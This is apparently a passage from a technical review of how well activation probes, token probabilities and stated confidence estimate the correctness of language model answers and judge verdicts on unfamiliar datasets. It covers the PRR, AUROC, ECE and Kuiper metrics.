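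Broad training therefore helps, but not enough in this experiment. A wider mixture might help more, since Liu and colleagues used up to 41 datasets. More examples from the same nine datasets would probably add little, since quadrupling the training data raised the leave-one-out PRR only from 0.36 to 0.40 on a smaller group of test sets.

The row for sequence probability is flat because the score needs no training and the test answers stay fixed. It is a baseline for measuring how much the probe loses, and it doesn't show that token probabilities stay reliable when the questions themselves become unfamiliar. The PRR of sequence probability varies considerably between test sets. With Llama, it is 0.69 on TriviaQA, 0.58 on SciQ and 0.45 on CoQA.

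The averages also hide differences in how well the probe transfers. A probe trained on medical questions scores 0.46 on TriviaQA but only 0.03 on CoQA, and the CoQA score accounts for much of the low average of 0.26. The scores are also noisy, because each comes from a single training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated some runs five times, the middle-layer probe trained on summaries averaged 0.29 on SciQ, with a standard deviation of 0.10, against 0.35 in the original run. The last-layer probe averaged −0.02, against −0.33 originally. This noise is too small to explain the gap to sequence probability, but it could explain the order of the three most distant settings and some of the strongly negative scores.

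PRR measures only ranking. Stacey and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score, so we can't tell from their results whether any of these scores would work as a probability. They also didn't test stated confidence or P(True).

Their survey of earlier work helps explain why published results conflict. Of the studies surveyed, 54% tested only one kind of shift, 46% had no strong untrained baseline, and no two used the same combination of out-of-domain datasets. A probe that keeps most of its accuracy in the leave-one-out setting can look robust if the study tests only that setting and doesn't compare the probe with sequence probability.

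### Long answers

| Long answers (PRR) | In-domain | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama: sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma: SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma: sequence probability | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

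On long answers, the probe has a large in-domain lead, but only because sequence probability is no better than chance. Out-of-domain, the probe also falls close to chance. Stacey and colleagues write that no probing method beats sequence probability out-of-domain, apart from the one HUQ-SATMD result, but this holds only for short answers. On long answers, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe scores higher than sequence probability in all eight out-of-domain comparisons, although a PRR of 0.12 or less is of little use for picking out bad summaries.

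Sequence probability probably fails here because it depends on wording, and a 37-word answer involves dozens of wording choices. Other untrained methods did little better, and even those that compare several sampled answers averaged at most 0.10. Training data can't have caused sequence probability's drop from 0.57 on short answers to −0.01 on long ones, so that drop is better evidence than the flat rows of how token probabilities perform on a new kind of task.

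### How much depends on the grader

Near-chance results on long answers may also reflect poor grading. To check the grader, AlignScore, one researcher compared pairs of answers until they had marked a clear preference in 50 pairs per dataset. Agreement was measured with Somers' D, which is 1 if the grader always ranks the researcher's preferred answer higher and 0 if its rankings are unrelated to the researcher's preferences. AlignScore reached 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.56. GPT-5, used as a judge, reached 0.52 on XSum.

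The results change when GPT-5 replaces AlignScore as the grader. When GPT-5 graded both the training and the test answers on PubMedQA, the middle-layer probes for Llama scored 0.69 in-domain, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on summaries. The same probes scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13 when AlignScore graded the test answers. The two graders evidently apply different criteria. One difference may be that AlignScore gives low marks when the model answers a PubMedQA question with only yes or no, as it sometimes does.

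The choice of grader also matters for short answers, and it casts some doubt on sequence probability's lead on SciQ. GPT-5 graded 93% of the SciQ answers as correct, so AlignScore is largely ranking answers that GPT-5 accepts. When GPT-5 grades the test answers, the PRR of the probe trained on summaries rises from 0.35 to 0.63. Answer length may also affect the comparison. On SciQ with Llama, sequence probability scores 0.58, but perplexity, which ranks answers the same way as length-normalized sequence probability, scores only 0.20. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the two forms score the same. If AlignScore gives longer SciQ answers lower marks, sequence probability would score higher simply because it also falls with length. Srey and colleagues cite earlier findings that a length bias shared by the grader and the score can distort such comparisons.

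The judge-graded results cover only SAPLMA, so it isn't clear whether sequence probability would still outperform it on SciQ under the judge's grades. The evidence from TriviaQA is firmer, because GPT-5 marks 37.5% of the answers there as wrong and SAPLMA's results are similar under both graders. With AlignScore, SAPLMA scores 0.74 in-domain but 0.48 or lower when trained on other data, compared with 0.69 for sequence probability.

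### Design choices that matter only on other data

Stacey and colleagues then varied the probe's design, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA as test sets. These are averages over six models:

| Input to the probe (PRR) | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
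| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

In-domain, the three designs score within 0.04 of each other. After training on a different task, the first scores more than twice as high as either of the others. A researcher who tests probes only on held-out answers from the training dataset has almost no way to notice this difference. Many published probes use the last layer or a single token, which may explain some of the pessimism about transfer. The middle layer isn't best for every model, though, as Qwen-2.5-3B did better with somewhat later layers.

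The token a probe reads also gives some evidence of what the probe has learned. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe on the last token before the answer scores 0.46 in-domain, 0.25 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.07 after training on a different task. At that token the model has processed the question but hasn't written any of the answer, so a probe that does fairly well there must rely largely on the question. This fits the suspicion of Kapoor and colleagues that probes partly learn which questions tend to be hard.

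One result helps to explain why sequence probability is hard to beat. When Stacey and colleagues trained the same kind of network on token probabilities instead of activations, it scored 0.19 in-domain and −0.30 after training on a different task. Unfitted sequence probability averages about 0.4 on the same models and test sets. The comparison isn't exact, because the network used the model's probabilities averaged over the answer, while sequence probability is their product. Still, token probabilities are clearly not robust in themselves. Sequence probability has no fitted weights that could work on one dataset and fail on another.

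The activations still contain information about correctness on a new dataset, and a probe refitted on that dataset can use it. Stacey and colleagues showed this with partial least squares, which reduces the activations to a few directions closely related to the grades (here two) and fits a linear prediction on them. A prediction fitted to SciQ answers had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the grades of new SciQ answers, while one fitted to summaries reached only 0.25 on the same answers. Fitting to summaries instead of the dataset being tested also lowered the correlation from 0.54 to 0.27 on TriviaQA and from 0.35 to −0.09 on PubMedQA. The prediction fitted to summaries had a correlation of 0.55 on its own training data, so the relation between activations and correctness differs between datasets.

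### Falling back on sequence probability

If a probe is better near its training data and sequence probability is better further away, a system could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues tested this with a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer's activations are from the training average, taking into account how widely the training activations spread in each direction:

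D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ their covariance matrix. For each test answer, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the answer's distance and find its rank r among the N training distances, counting from the smallest.
2. Divide by N + 1 to get R, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Give sequence probability a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The probe gets whatever weight remains.
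4. Replace both scores with their ranks among all the test answers, and take the weighted average.

Sequence probability and the probe get equal weight when an answer is close to the training average. At R = 0.3, the weights are 0.8 for sequence probability and 0.2 for the probe, and the probe gets no weight beyond the median training distance. Even in-domain, the probe's average weight would be only one eighth if the test distances were distributed like the training distances.

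This small contribution is enough to help on short answers. With Llama, Hybrid Back-Off scores 0.66 in-domain, above both the probe (0.63) and sequence probability (0.57), and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting. In the three more distant settings it scores 0.57, the same as sequence probability, because the method ignores the probe when the distance measure indicates that the data are outside the probe's range. With Gemma it scores 0.67 in-domain, but in the leave-one-out setting it scores 0.61, below the 0.64 from sequence probability alone.

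On long answers the method does worse than the probe alone, because it falls back on a score that carries no information. In-domain, it gets 0.20 with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma, while the probe alone gets 0.32 with both. It also needs the whole test set before it can rank anything, so scoring answers as they arrive would require a stored set to rank them against. Its output is a rank, so anyone who needs probabilities would still have to recalibrate it.

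### Nineteen inputs compared

Srey and colleagues focused on the probe's input. They compared the AUROC of probes using 19 types of features on seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. They count each format as a task. By default, they used linear probes trained on about 800 graded answers per dataset.

| Input to the probe (AUROC) | In-domain | Another dataset, same task | Another task |
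|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations at the last token, last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio (attention to the input) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Average top-token probability | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The in-domain column averages five models, while the other two come from Qwen3-8B alone, so small changes along a row mean little. Overall, as in ProbeDrift, raw activations and attention do best in-domain but lose much of their advantage on another task.

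Internal Variance loses almost nothing. It compresses the model's activations and output into three numbers. One of them, circular variance, measures how much the activations point in different directions from layer to layer:

V = 1 − ‖ (1/(L+1)) · Σ_l h̄_l / ‖h̄_l‖ ‖,

where h̄_l is the average activation vector at layer l, and l runs from 0 to L. V is 0 if all the vectors point the same way. The second number, the covariance determinant, measures how widely the layers spread. The third is the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

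Srey and colleagues conclude that structured and compressed features transfer better. Most of the evidence for this comes from Internal Variance itself. A probe trained on the ten highest token probabilities loses nearly as much performance from in-domain to cross-task data as one trained on the raw activations, and ends up scoring lower. A probe that uses only the covariance determinant improves, from 0.53 in-domain to 0.66 on another task, but Srey and colleagues don't count this as good transfer. Such a probe mainly has to learn whether high values mean right or wrong, and it learned opposite rules from different training sets. The ranking of the features also changed considerably with Gemma-3-12B.

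The low score of the average top-token probability doesn't contradict ProbeDrift's results for sequence probability, because these are different measures, although both are called MSP. Srey and colleagues average the highest probability at each token and pass the result through a fitted probe. In the yes/no and multiple-choice formats, the model also has to write "Answer:" first, and these predictable tokens probably make the average less informative.

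The activation probes also differ in how well they transfer. Of the two single-vector inputs, the average over all layers and tokens transfers better than the last layer at the last token, as ProbeDrift's results would suggest. None of the 19 feature types uses a middle layer alone, which held up best in ProbeDrift.

Calibration was imperfect even in-domain, where the averaged activations had an ECE of 0.23 and Internal Variance had the lowest ECE, 0.15. On other data, the features with the best AUROC were not necessarily the best calibrated.

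### Linear or larger probes

The two studies differ on how a probe's size affects transfer. Srey and colleagues found that larger networks generally transferred worse than linear probes, perhaps because they fit patterns specific to one dataset. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust than SAPLMA, and that adding or removing SAPLMA layers made little difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the linear probes were trained. Stacey and colleagues fitted linear probes to middle-layer activations in two ways. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, gave a PRR of 0.24 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.26 after training on a different task, close to SAPLMA's 0.29 and 0.25. Solving directly for the best-fitting weights gave only 0.12 and 0.05 in the same two settings. Each activation vector has more than 3,000 numbers, so with 1,800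 examples a direct solution can fit the training grades exactly, including their accidental features. Penalizing large weights or first reducing the number of dimensions made the direct solution somewhat more robust.

Srey and colleagues trained their linear probes by gradient descent and stopped when results on held-out data no longer improved, so their probes resemble the more robust kind. It is still disputed whether a larger network is harmful or merely unnecessary, but neither study gives a reason to expect one to fix poor transfer.

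### Scoring long text one claim at a time

Srey and colleagues also tested probes on long text, after splitting it into single factual claims. Three models wrote about 500 people, places, works and events. Another model extracted the claims, and GPT-5.4 Mini marked each as right or wrong. The researchers trained a linear probe on 256 claims from one set of biographies, using the activations at the last token of the last layer. They tested it on that set and on eight others, which covered films, cities, inventions and other topics. Here the baseline was the average top-token probability itself, with no probe trained on it.

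| AUROC | Probe, same biographies | Token probability, same biographies | Probe, eight other sets | Token probability, eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

With Qwen and Gemma, the probe beats token probability on the biographies it was trained on but not on the other sets, and its lead with Gemma is too small to matter. With Llama, it does worse on every set. The judge had reference texts only for the first set of biographies, so its labels for the others may be less accurate, but the labels are the same for both scores. Token probability is well above chance here, unlike on ProbeDrift's long answers. This may be because splitting a text into claims recovers some of the signal that the wording of a whole paragraph hides, but the texts and graders also differ.

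Probes trained on all seven question datasets did no better with raw activations, scoring 0.55 to 0.59 on the eight other sets. Internal Variance scored 0.59 to 0.68, about the same as the entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no labels.

The probe can also use activations from a model other than the one that wrote the text. Srey and colleagues had the smaller Qwen3-4B read Qwen3-8B's claims, and an Internal Variance probe trained on Qwen3-4B scored 0.69 on the eight other sets, against 0.68 with Qwen3-8B's own activations. The result varied with the choice of reader and feature, and the same kind of probe scored 0.64 with Gemma-3-12B as the reader. At least some of what a probe detects must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text, so the method can also be used when the writing model's activations are unavailable.

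## Language models as judges: where stated confidence overtakes the probe

In December 2025, Radharapu and colleagues compared the calibration of probes with that of stated confidence, a comparison missing from the ProbeDrift experiments. Their two unfamiliar test sets gave opposite results, and much of this difference comes from how often the models were right.

### The judges, the probe and the tests

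The models in this study act as judges. Each one reads a question and two responses, writes out its reasoning, and decides which response is better. Developers use such verdicts to rank models and train new ones. The confidence score has to predict whether the verdict is right.

Radharapu and colleagues tested eight open-weight judges. Three are general models given a judging prompt (Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B), and three are their finetuned counterparts from the J1 family. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama versions by reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. The last two judges, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

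The probe reads the hidden state h of a middle layer at the last token. It is a linear regression without a sigmoid, and its score is w·h + b, clipped to between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted it with a Brier loss on 4,000 verdicts from PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). In half of these, the right verdict is the response that a person preferred. The other half, PPE Correctness, pairs responses to questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding.

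The prompt includes an instruction to state any doubts in the reasoning, before the verdict. The probe can therefore pick up doubts the judge writes down as well as anything it doesn't. The judge states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 after its verdict.

JudgeBench has 620 pairs, which *GRP* (2025) splits into 350 from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pair has one objectively better answer to a question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, so the test is fairly similar to PPE Correctness. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs and is more varied. *RewardBench* (2024) lists ordinary chat, trick questions, reasoning and code, and safety cases in which the better response refuses a dangerous request.

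### A reversal on RewardBench

The table gives results for two prompted judges and one finetuned judge. The accuracies come from the runs with stated confidence, and those for PPE Correctness are simple averages over its five parts.

| Judge | Test set | Verdicts correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | PPE Correctness (in-domain) | 56% | 0.174 | 0.075 |
| Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 55% | 0.188 | 0.119 |
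| Llama 8B | RewardBench | 74% | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | PPE Correctness (in-domain) | 65% | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| J1 Llama 8B | PPE Correctness (in-domain) | 60% | 0.213 | 0.069 |
| J1 Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 55% | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| J1 Llama 8B | RewardBench | 84% | 0.007 | 0.190 |

The same pattern holds for all eight judges on the two unfamiliar sets. The probe has a lower ECE than stated confidence on JudgeBench, although the difference is only 0.0004 with GPT-OSS-20B, and stated confidence has the lower ECE on RewardBench. The paper's summary that probes "generalize robustly to unseen evaluation domains" fits only the JudgeBench results.

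Radharapu and colleagues tested token probabilities only for ranking, on JudgeBench, and did not include them in the calibration comparison. The calibration results therefore can't show how sequence probability, the strongest rival in the previous section, would have done.

With Llama Scout on RewardBench, the winner depends on the metric. Stated confidence has the lower ECE (0.067 against 0.088), but the probe has the lower Kuiper statistic (0.068 against 0.074). Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend statistics of this kind because they need no bins. The version used for the judges weights each verdict by its score:

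C_k = (1/n) · Σ_{j≤k} (y_j − s_j) · s_j, Kuiper = max C_k − min C_k,

where C_k is the running total over the k lowest scores, s_j is the j-th lowest score, y_j is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and C₀ = 0. Zero is perfect.

ECE gives an error at a score of 0.3 the same weight as one at 0.9, while the weighted Kuiper statistic gives it a third of the weight. If more of the probe's errors with Scout occur at low scores, that could explain why the two metrics rank the methods differently. The Kuiper weighting suits a system that acts on confident verdicts and passes the rest to a person, but it is less suitable where low scores also have to be accurate probabilities.

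### Why an easy test favours a confident score

ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The proof takes two lines:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m| ≥ |Σ_m (n_m / n) · (acc_m − conf_m)|

= |accuracy − mean confidence|.

The first line holds because adding the gaps before taking the absolute value lets positive and negative gaps cancel. The second holds because the weighted average over the bins equals the average over all the answers. If all the gaps have the same sign, nothing cancels and the two sides are equal. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove the same inequality without bins.

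A hypothetical score that is always 0.95 has an ECE of 0.30 on a test where the model gets 65% right. On an easier test where the model gets 93% right, its ECE falls to 0.02, although the score is just as uninformative. A hypothetical probe whose scores average 0.78 on the easier test has an ECE of at least 0.15 there, much worse than the constant score's, however well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

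The Kuiper statistic has the same weakness. It is at least as large as the final running total, so it also reflects an average offset between score and outcome. For the constant score, the weighted version is 0.285 on the harder test and 0.019 on the easier one.

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a lower bound on calibration error, so a large gap proves poor calibration. But calibration can also be poor when the gap is small. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a score that is 1/4 for half the answers and 3/4 for the rest. If the low-scored answers are right three times in four and the high-scored ones once in four, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap is zero, but the calibration error is 0.5.

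### Stated confidence that hardly moves

The inequality also limits what the judges' average stated confidence could have been, which the paper doesn't report. J1 Llama 8B was right in 84.4% of its RewardBench verdicts, with an ECE of 0.007, so its stated confidence must have averaged between 0.837 and 0.851. On JudgeBench it was right in 54.9%, with an ECE of 0.263, so the average was at most 0.812. It was probably close to that, since the paper's diagrams show stated confidence mostly above accuracy. The judge's accuracy was therefore 30 points higher on RewardBench than on JudgeBench, but its average stated confidence was perhaps only three points higher. Its ECE was low on RewardBench because its accuracy there happened to match its usual confidence.

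Comparing two benchmarks can't show whether difficulty alone has this effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, varied difficulty within a single task. They gave eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, asked for a guess of the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They used official life tables to find the actual probabilities. For a margin of one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by much less than accuracy did.

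The effect was very strong in Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 Llama 8B. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope near 1 means confidence barely responds to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means overconfidence doesn't grow as the task gets harder. Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 0.94, while the five reasoning models averaged 0.17.

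Two other studies support this. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), stated confidence exceeded accuracy by more on hard tasks than on standard ones for all twelve models tested. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of the eight judges, the gap was 0.17 on standard tasks and 0.42 on hard ones.

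The reasoning models' low slopes suggest that the reversal may be weaker with judges whose confidence follows difficulty more closely. A newer model's confidence won't necessarily do so, though. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the stated confidence of frontier models, found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

### Is the probe conservative?

Radharapu and colleagues explain the RewardBench result partly by the models' high accuracy there, which makes stated confidence look well calibrated even though it tends to be too high. They also argue that the probe is conservative, giving high scores to fewer verdicts, and that those verdicts are more often right. They consider this desirable in medicine, law and finance, where a confident mistake can have serious consequences.

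The evidence for the first part is good, and Llama Scout adds to it. Scout found RewardBench hard, getting only 62% right, and the gap between the two methods nearly closed. But a hard test doesn't always favour the probe. On the coding part of PPE Correctness, Scout was right half the time, no better than guessing, yet its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.016 against the probe's 0.051. Since ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, that confidence must have averaged about one half. The comparison depends on how close average confidence happens to be to accuracy, whether the test is easy or hard.

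The second part is less convincing, because the probe isn't conservative on every easy test. Qwen 32B was right 95.6% of the time on a set of mathematics problems in PPE Correctness, where the probe's ECE was 0.032, slightly better than the 0.036 of stated confidence. If the probe's verdicts were about as accurate as Qwen 32B's, its scores must have averaged at least 0.92. On RewardBench, Qwen 32B was nearly as accurate (93.8%), but the probe, which had trained on PPE and not on RewardBench, had an ECE of 0.106. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, since its probe had a much worse ECE than stated confidence even on the familiar mathematics problems (0.079 against 0.012).

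Low scores on RewardBench may therefore be a failure of transfer. A probe trained on PPE is unlikely to have learned to recognize a sound verdict about a refusal, and if its features respond weakly to such cases, its scores may stay near the average of its training data. Those scores would look cautious, but the same probe would be overconfident on an unfamiliar test that was harder than the training data.

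The training loss matters as well. Radharapu and colleagues also trained probes with cross-entropy, the more common choice. These are the ECEs with Llama 70B:

| Training loss | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.120 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.150 | 0.218 | 0.065 |

The cross-entropy probe resembles stated confidence, with poor calibration on the harder sets and better calibration on RewardBench. Qwen 32B showed the same pattern, as did GPT-OSS-20B on RewardBench. The caution therefore seems to come from this training recipe, and other probes may not share it. The comparison may be flawed, because the paper describes using the probe's raw output, cut off at 0 and 1, as the score. Under cross-entropy, the raw output is normally a log-odds value, and treating it as a probability would distort the scores. The Brier-loss probe's ECE on RewardBench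 is also 0.120 here, well above the 0.067 in the main results, so these figures apparently vary between training runs.

The claim about the most confident verdicts has a different problem, because applying the same threshold to both methods can favor the one with lower scores. Suppose two scores rank all verdicts identically, but one is always 0.15 lower. Fewer verdicts will exceed 0.8 on the lower score, and if higher-ranked verdicts are more often right, a larger share of those will be right. The lower score then looks more trustworthy, although both contain the same information. A fair comparison would take the same number of verdicts from each method, such as its top 20%, and compare their accuracy.

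None of the experiments varies accuracy alone. JudgeBench and RewardBench also differ in subject, in what makes a response better, and in the models that wrote the responses. Radharapu and colleagues could have isolated accuracy without rerunning any model, by randomly removing correct RewardBench verdicts until accuracy matched JudgeBench's. This would create a pure label shift, with the remaining verdicts and their scores unchanged. If the probe then outperformed stated confidence, accuracy would explain the reversal; otherwise, something about RewardBench itself would have to be responsible.

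### Ranking, and a score with no information

The AUROCs on JudgeBench give a much less favourable picture of the probe than the ECEs do. Radharapu and colleagues report them for seven judges:

| Judge (AUROC on JudgeBench) | Maximum token probability | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
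| J1 Llama 8B | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

With Llama 70B, the probe's ECE is roughly half that of stated confidence, but the probe ranks the verdicts no better. With 620 verdicts, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the probe's leads in AUROC are small enough to be only weak evidence that it ranks better. The Llama 8B probe's AUROC of 0.524 is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

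A probe can get a good ECE without any ranking ability, because it learns the base rate in training. Llama 8B was right in about 57% of verdicts on PPE. A constant score of 0.57 would have an ECE of about 0.01 on PPE Correctness, 0.02 on JudgeBench and 0.17 on RewardBench. The first two are lower than the real probe's 0.075 and 0.119. The probe's advantage over stated confidence on JudgeBench may therefore reflect little more than a similar base rate in the training data. Stated confidence was not fitted to that base rate, and a later section covers results with recalibrated baselines.

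The Llama 70B results show that the probe can do more than repeat the base rate. A constant score equal to Llama's accuracy on the training data, about 0.66, would have an ECE of 0.23 on RewardBench, which the probe hadn't trained on. The probe's ECE was 0.067. Assuming again that accuracy was similar in the probe's own runs, its average score must have risen to at least 0.82, which matches most of the increase in accuracy.

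Afrin and Shihab use Brier score and log loss as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one, so that a constant score doesn't look strong merely because it matches the base rate. In the invented easy test, suppose the probe that averages 0.78 gives 0.80 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one. Its ECE is worse than that of the constant 0.95 (0.22 against 0.02), but its Brier score is better (0.055 against 0.066), and so is its AUROC (1 against 0.5). An upward correction would fix the probe's calibration.

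Radharapu and colleagues report neither measure for RewardBench. A high AUROC there would mean the probe needed only recalibration, while one near 0.5 would mean it needed retraining on the new kind of verdict.

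## Probes trained on trivia, tested on other facts and on mathematics

In September 2026, Xi and colleagues reported calibration and ranking for a probe trained on trivia and tested on answers to other factual questions.

### Three other sets of facts

They tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, sampling ten responses to each question. The probe reads the last token before the answer. It was trained on 10,000 other TriviaQA questions, so TriviaQA is the in-domain test. EntityQuestions covers simple facts about named people, places and works. NQ-open contains questions that people typed into Google, and SimpleQA contains short questions that language models often get wrong. Middle layers transferred best, as in ProbeDrift.

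These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Test set | Answers correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

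Accuracy is 46 points lower on EntityQuestions than on TriviaQA, yet the probe is just as well calibrated. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the probe's average score on EntityQuestions must lie between 0.25 and 0.28. Always giving a score of 0.735, the base rate in the training data, would produce an ECE of 0.47. The probe therefore did much more than repeat that rate, which is possible when the activations already indicate which questions the model can't answer. Stated confidence fell far less, averaging 0.90 on TriviaQA and, if it was too high at every level, about 0.8 on EntityQuestions.

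The figure of 0.014 is partly luck. Xi and colleagues found 40 versions of the Qwen probe, with different layers and settings, that did about equally well on TriviaQA validation data. Someone with only TriviaQA labels could have picked any of them. The worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. But even these figures are far below those of stated confidence. With Ministral too, the probe had the better ECE, AUROC and Brier score on every dataset.

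Missing confidence scores don't explain the gap either. Qwen gave no usable confidence in 28% of its NQ-open responses, but the methods ranked in the same order when Xi and colleagues compared them only on questions where most responses had a score.

Ranking is weakest on SimpleQA. In a second evaluation of the same probe design, the AUROC there was 0.670, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 either way, against 0.627 for stated confidence, with about 0.04 either way. The lead may therefore be small. The Brier score shows how little the probe could separate on this test. Using the same bins as for ECE, it splits approximately into three parts:

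Brier ≈ Σ_m (n_m / n) · (conf_m − acc_m)² − Σ_m (n_m / n) · (acc_m − acc)² + acc · (1 − acc).

The first part of the Brier score is calibration error. The second part, which is subtracted, measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so it is larger when the probe's scores separate right from wrong answers. The third depends only on overall accuracy, acc. On EntityQuestions, the probe's calibration error is close to zero, and subtracting the second part, 0.098, halves the third, 0.196. On SimpleQA, the calibration error is 0.019 and the second part is only 0.004, which leaves a Brier score of 0.076. Giving every answer a score of 0.066 would do better than the probe, with a Brier score of about 0.06, but choosing that constant would require SimpleQA answers already marked right or wrong.

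### Token probability and recalibrated confidence

Sequence probability was the score to beat in ProbeDrift, but a similar score, the average probability of the answer's tokens, did worst in Xi and colleagues' experiment. With Qwen, it had an AUROC of 0.636 on TriviaQA, 0.724 on EntityQuestions, 0.557 on NQ-open and 0.477 on SimpleQA. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.897, so it gave very high probabilities to answers that were nearly all wrong. The chain of thought is a likely cause, because the model has usually named its answer there, as in the York case, and then repeats it. ProbeDrift's short answers came from models that don't reason at length first. This explanation would account for much of the disagreement about token probabilities, but neither experiment tests it by switching reasoning on and off.

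Xi and colleagues also let stated confidence benefit from marked answers. They fitted an isotonic map to it on TriviaQA and applied the map unchanged to the other datasets.

| Qwen3-14B, ECE | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.529 | 0.436 | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.267 | 0.245 | 0.310 |
| Probe (second evaluation) | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 0.089 |

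Recalibration removes the probe's entire lead in ECE on TriviaQA, but only about half of the error in stated confidence on the other datasets. The recalibration map reflects how often Qwen is right when it states, say, 95 on a TriviaQA question, and Qwen is right much less often when it states 95 on EntityQuestions. Recalibration leaves the ranking essentially unchanged, so the probe keeps its lead in AUROC on every dataset. This is good evidence that the probe's advantage on unfamiliar facts comes from the activations and not merely from having labels.

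### A ranking that transfers to mathematics without its scale

In the same study, the TriviaQA probe still ranks solutions usefully on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated there. A user could still send the lowest-scoring solutions to a person for checking. To get usable probabilities, the user would need some marked mathematics answers, but not necessarily a new probe.

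The probe has nearly the opposite problem on SimpleQA. Its scores are low, as they should be when most answers are wrong, and its ECE is moderate, but the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

### Which question, or which answer

A small example shows how far the pooled and within-question AUROCs can differ. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. Every answer to the first question gets a score of 0.9, and every answer to the second gets 0.1.

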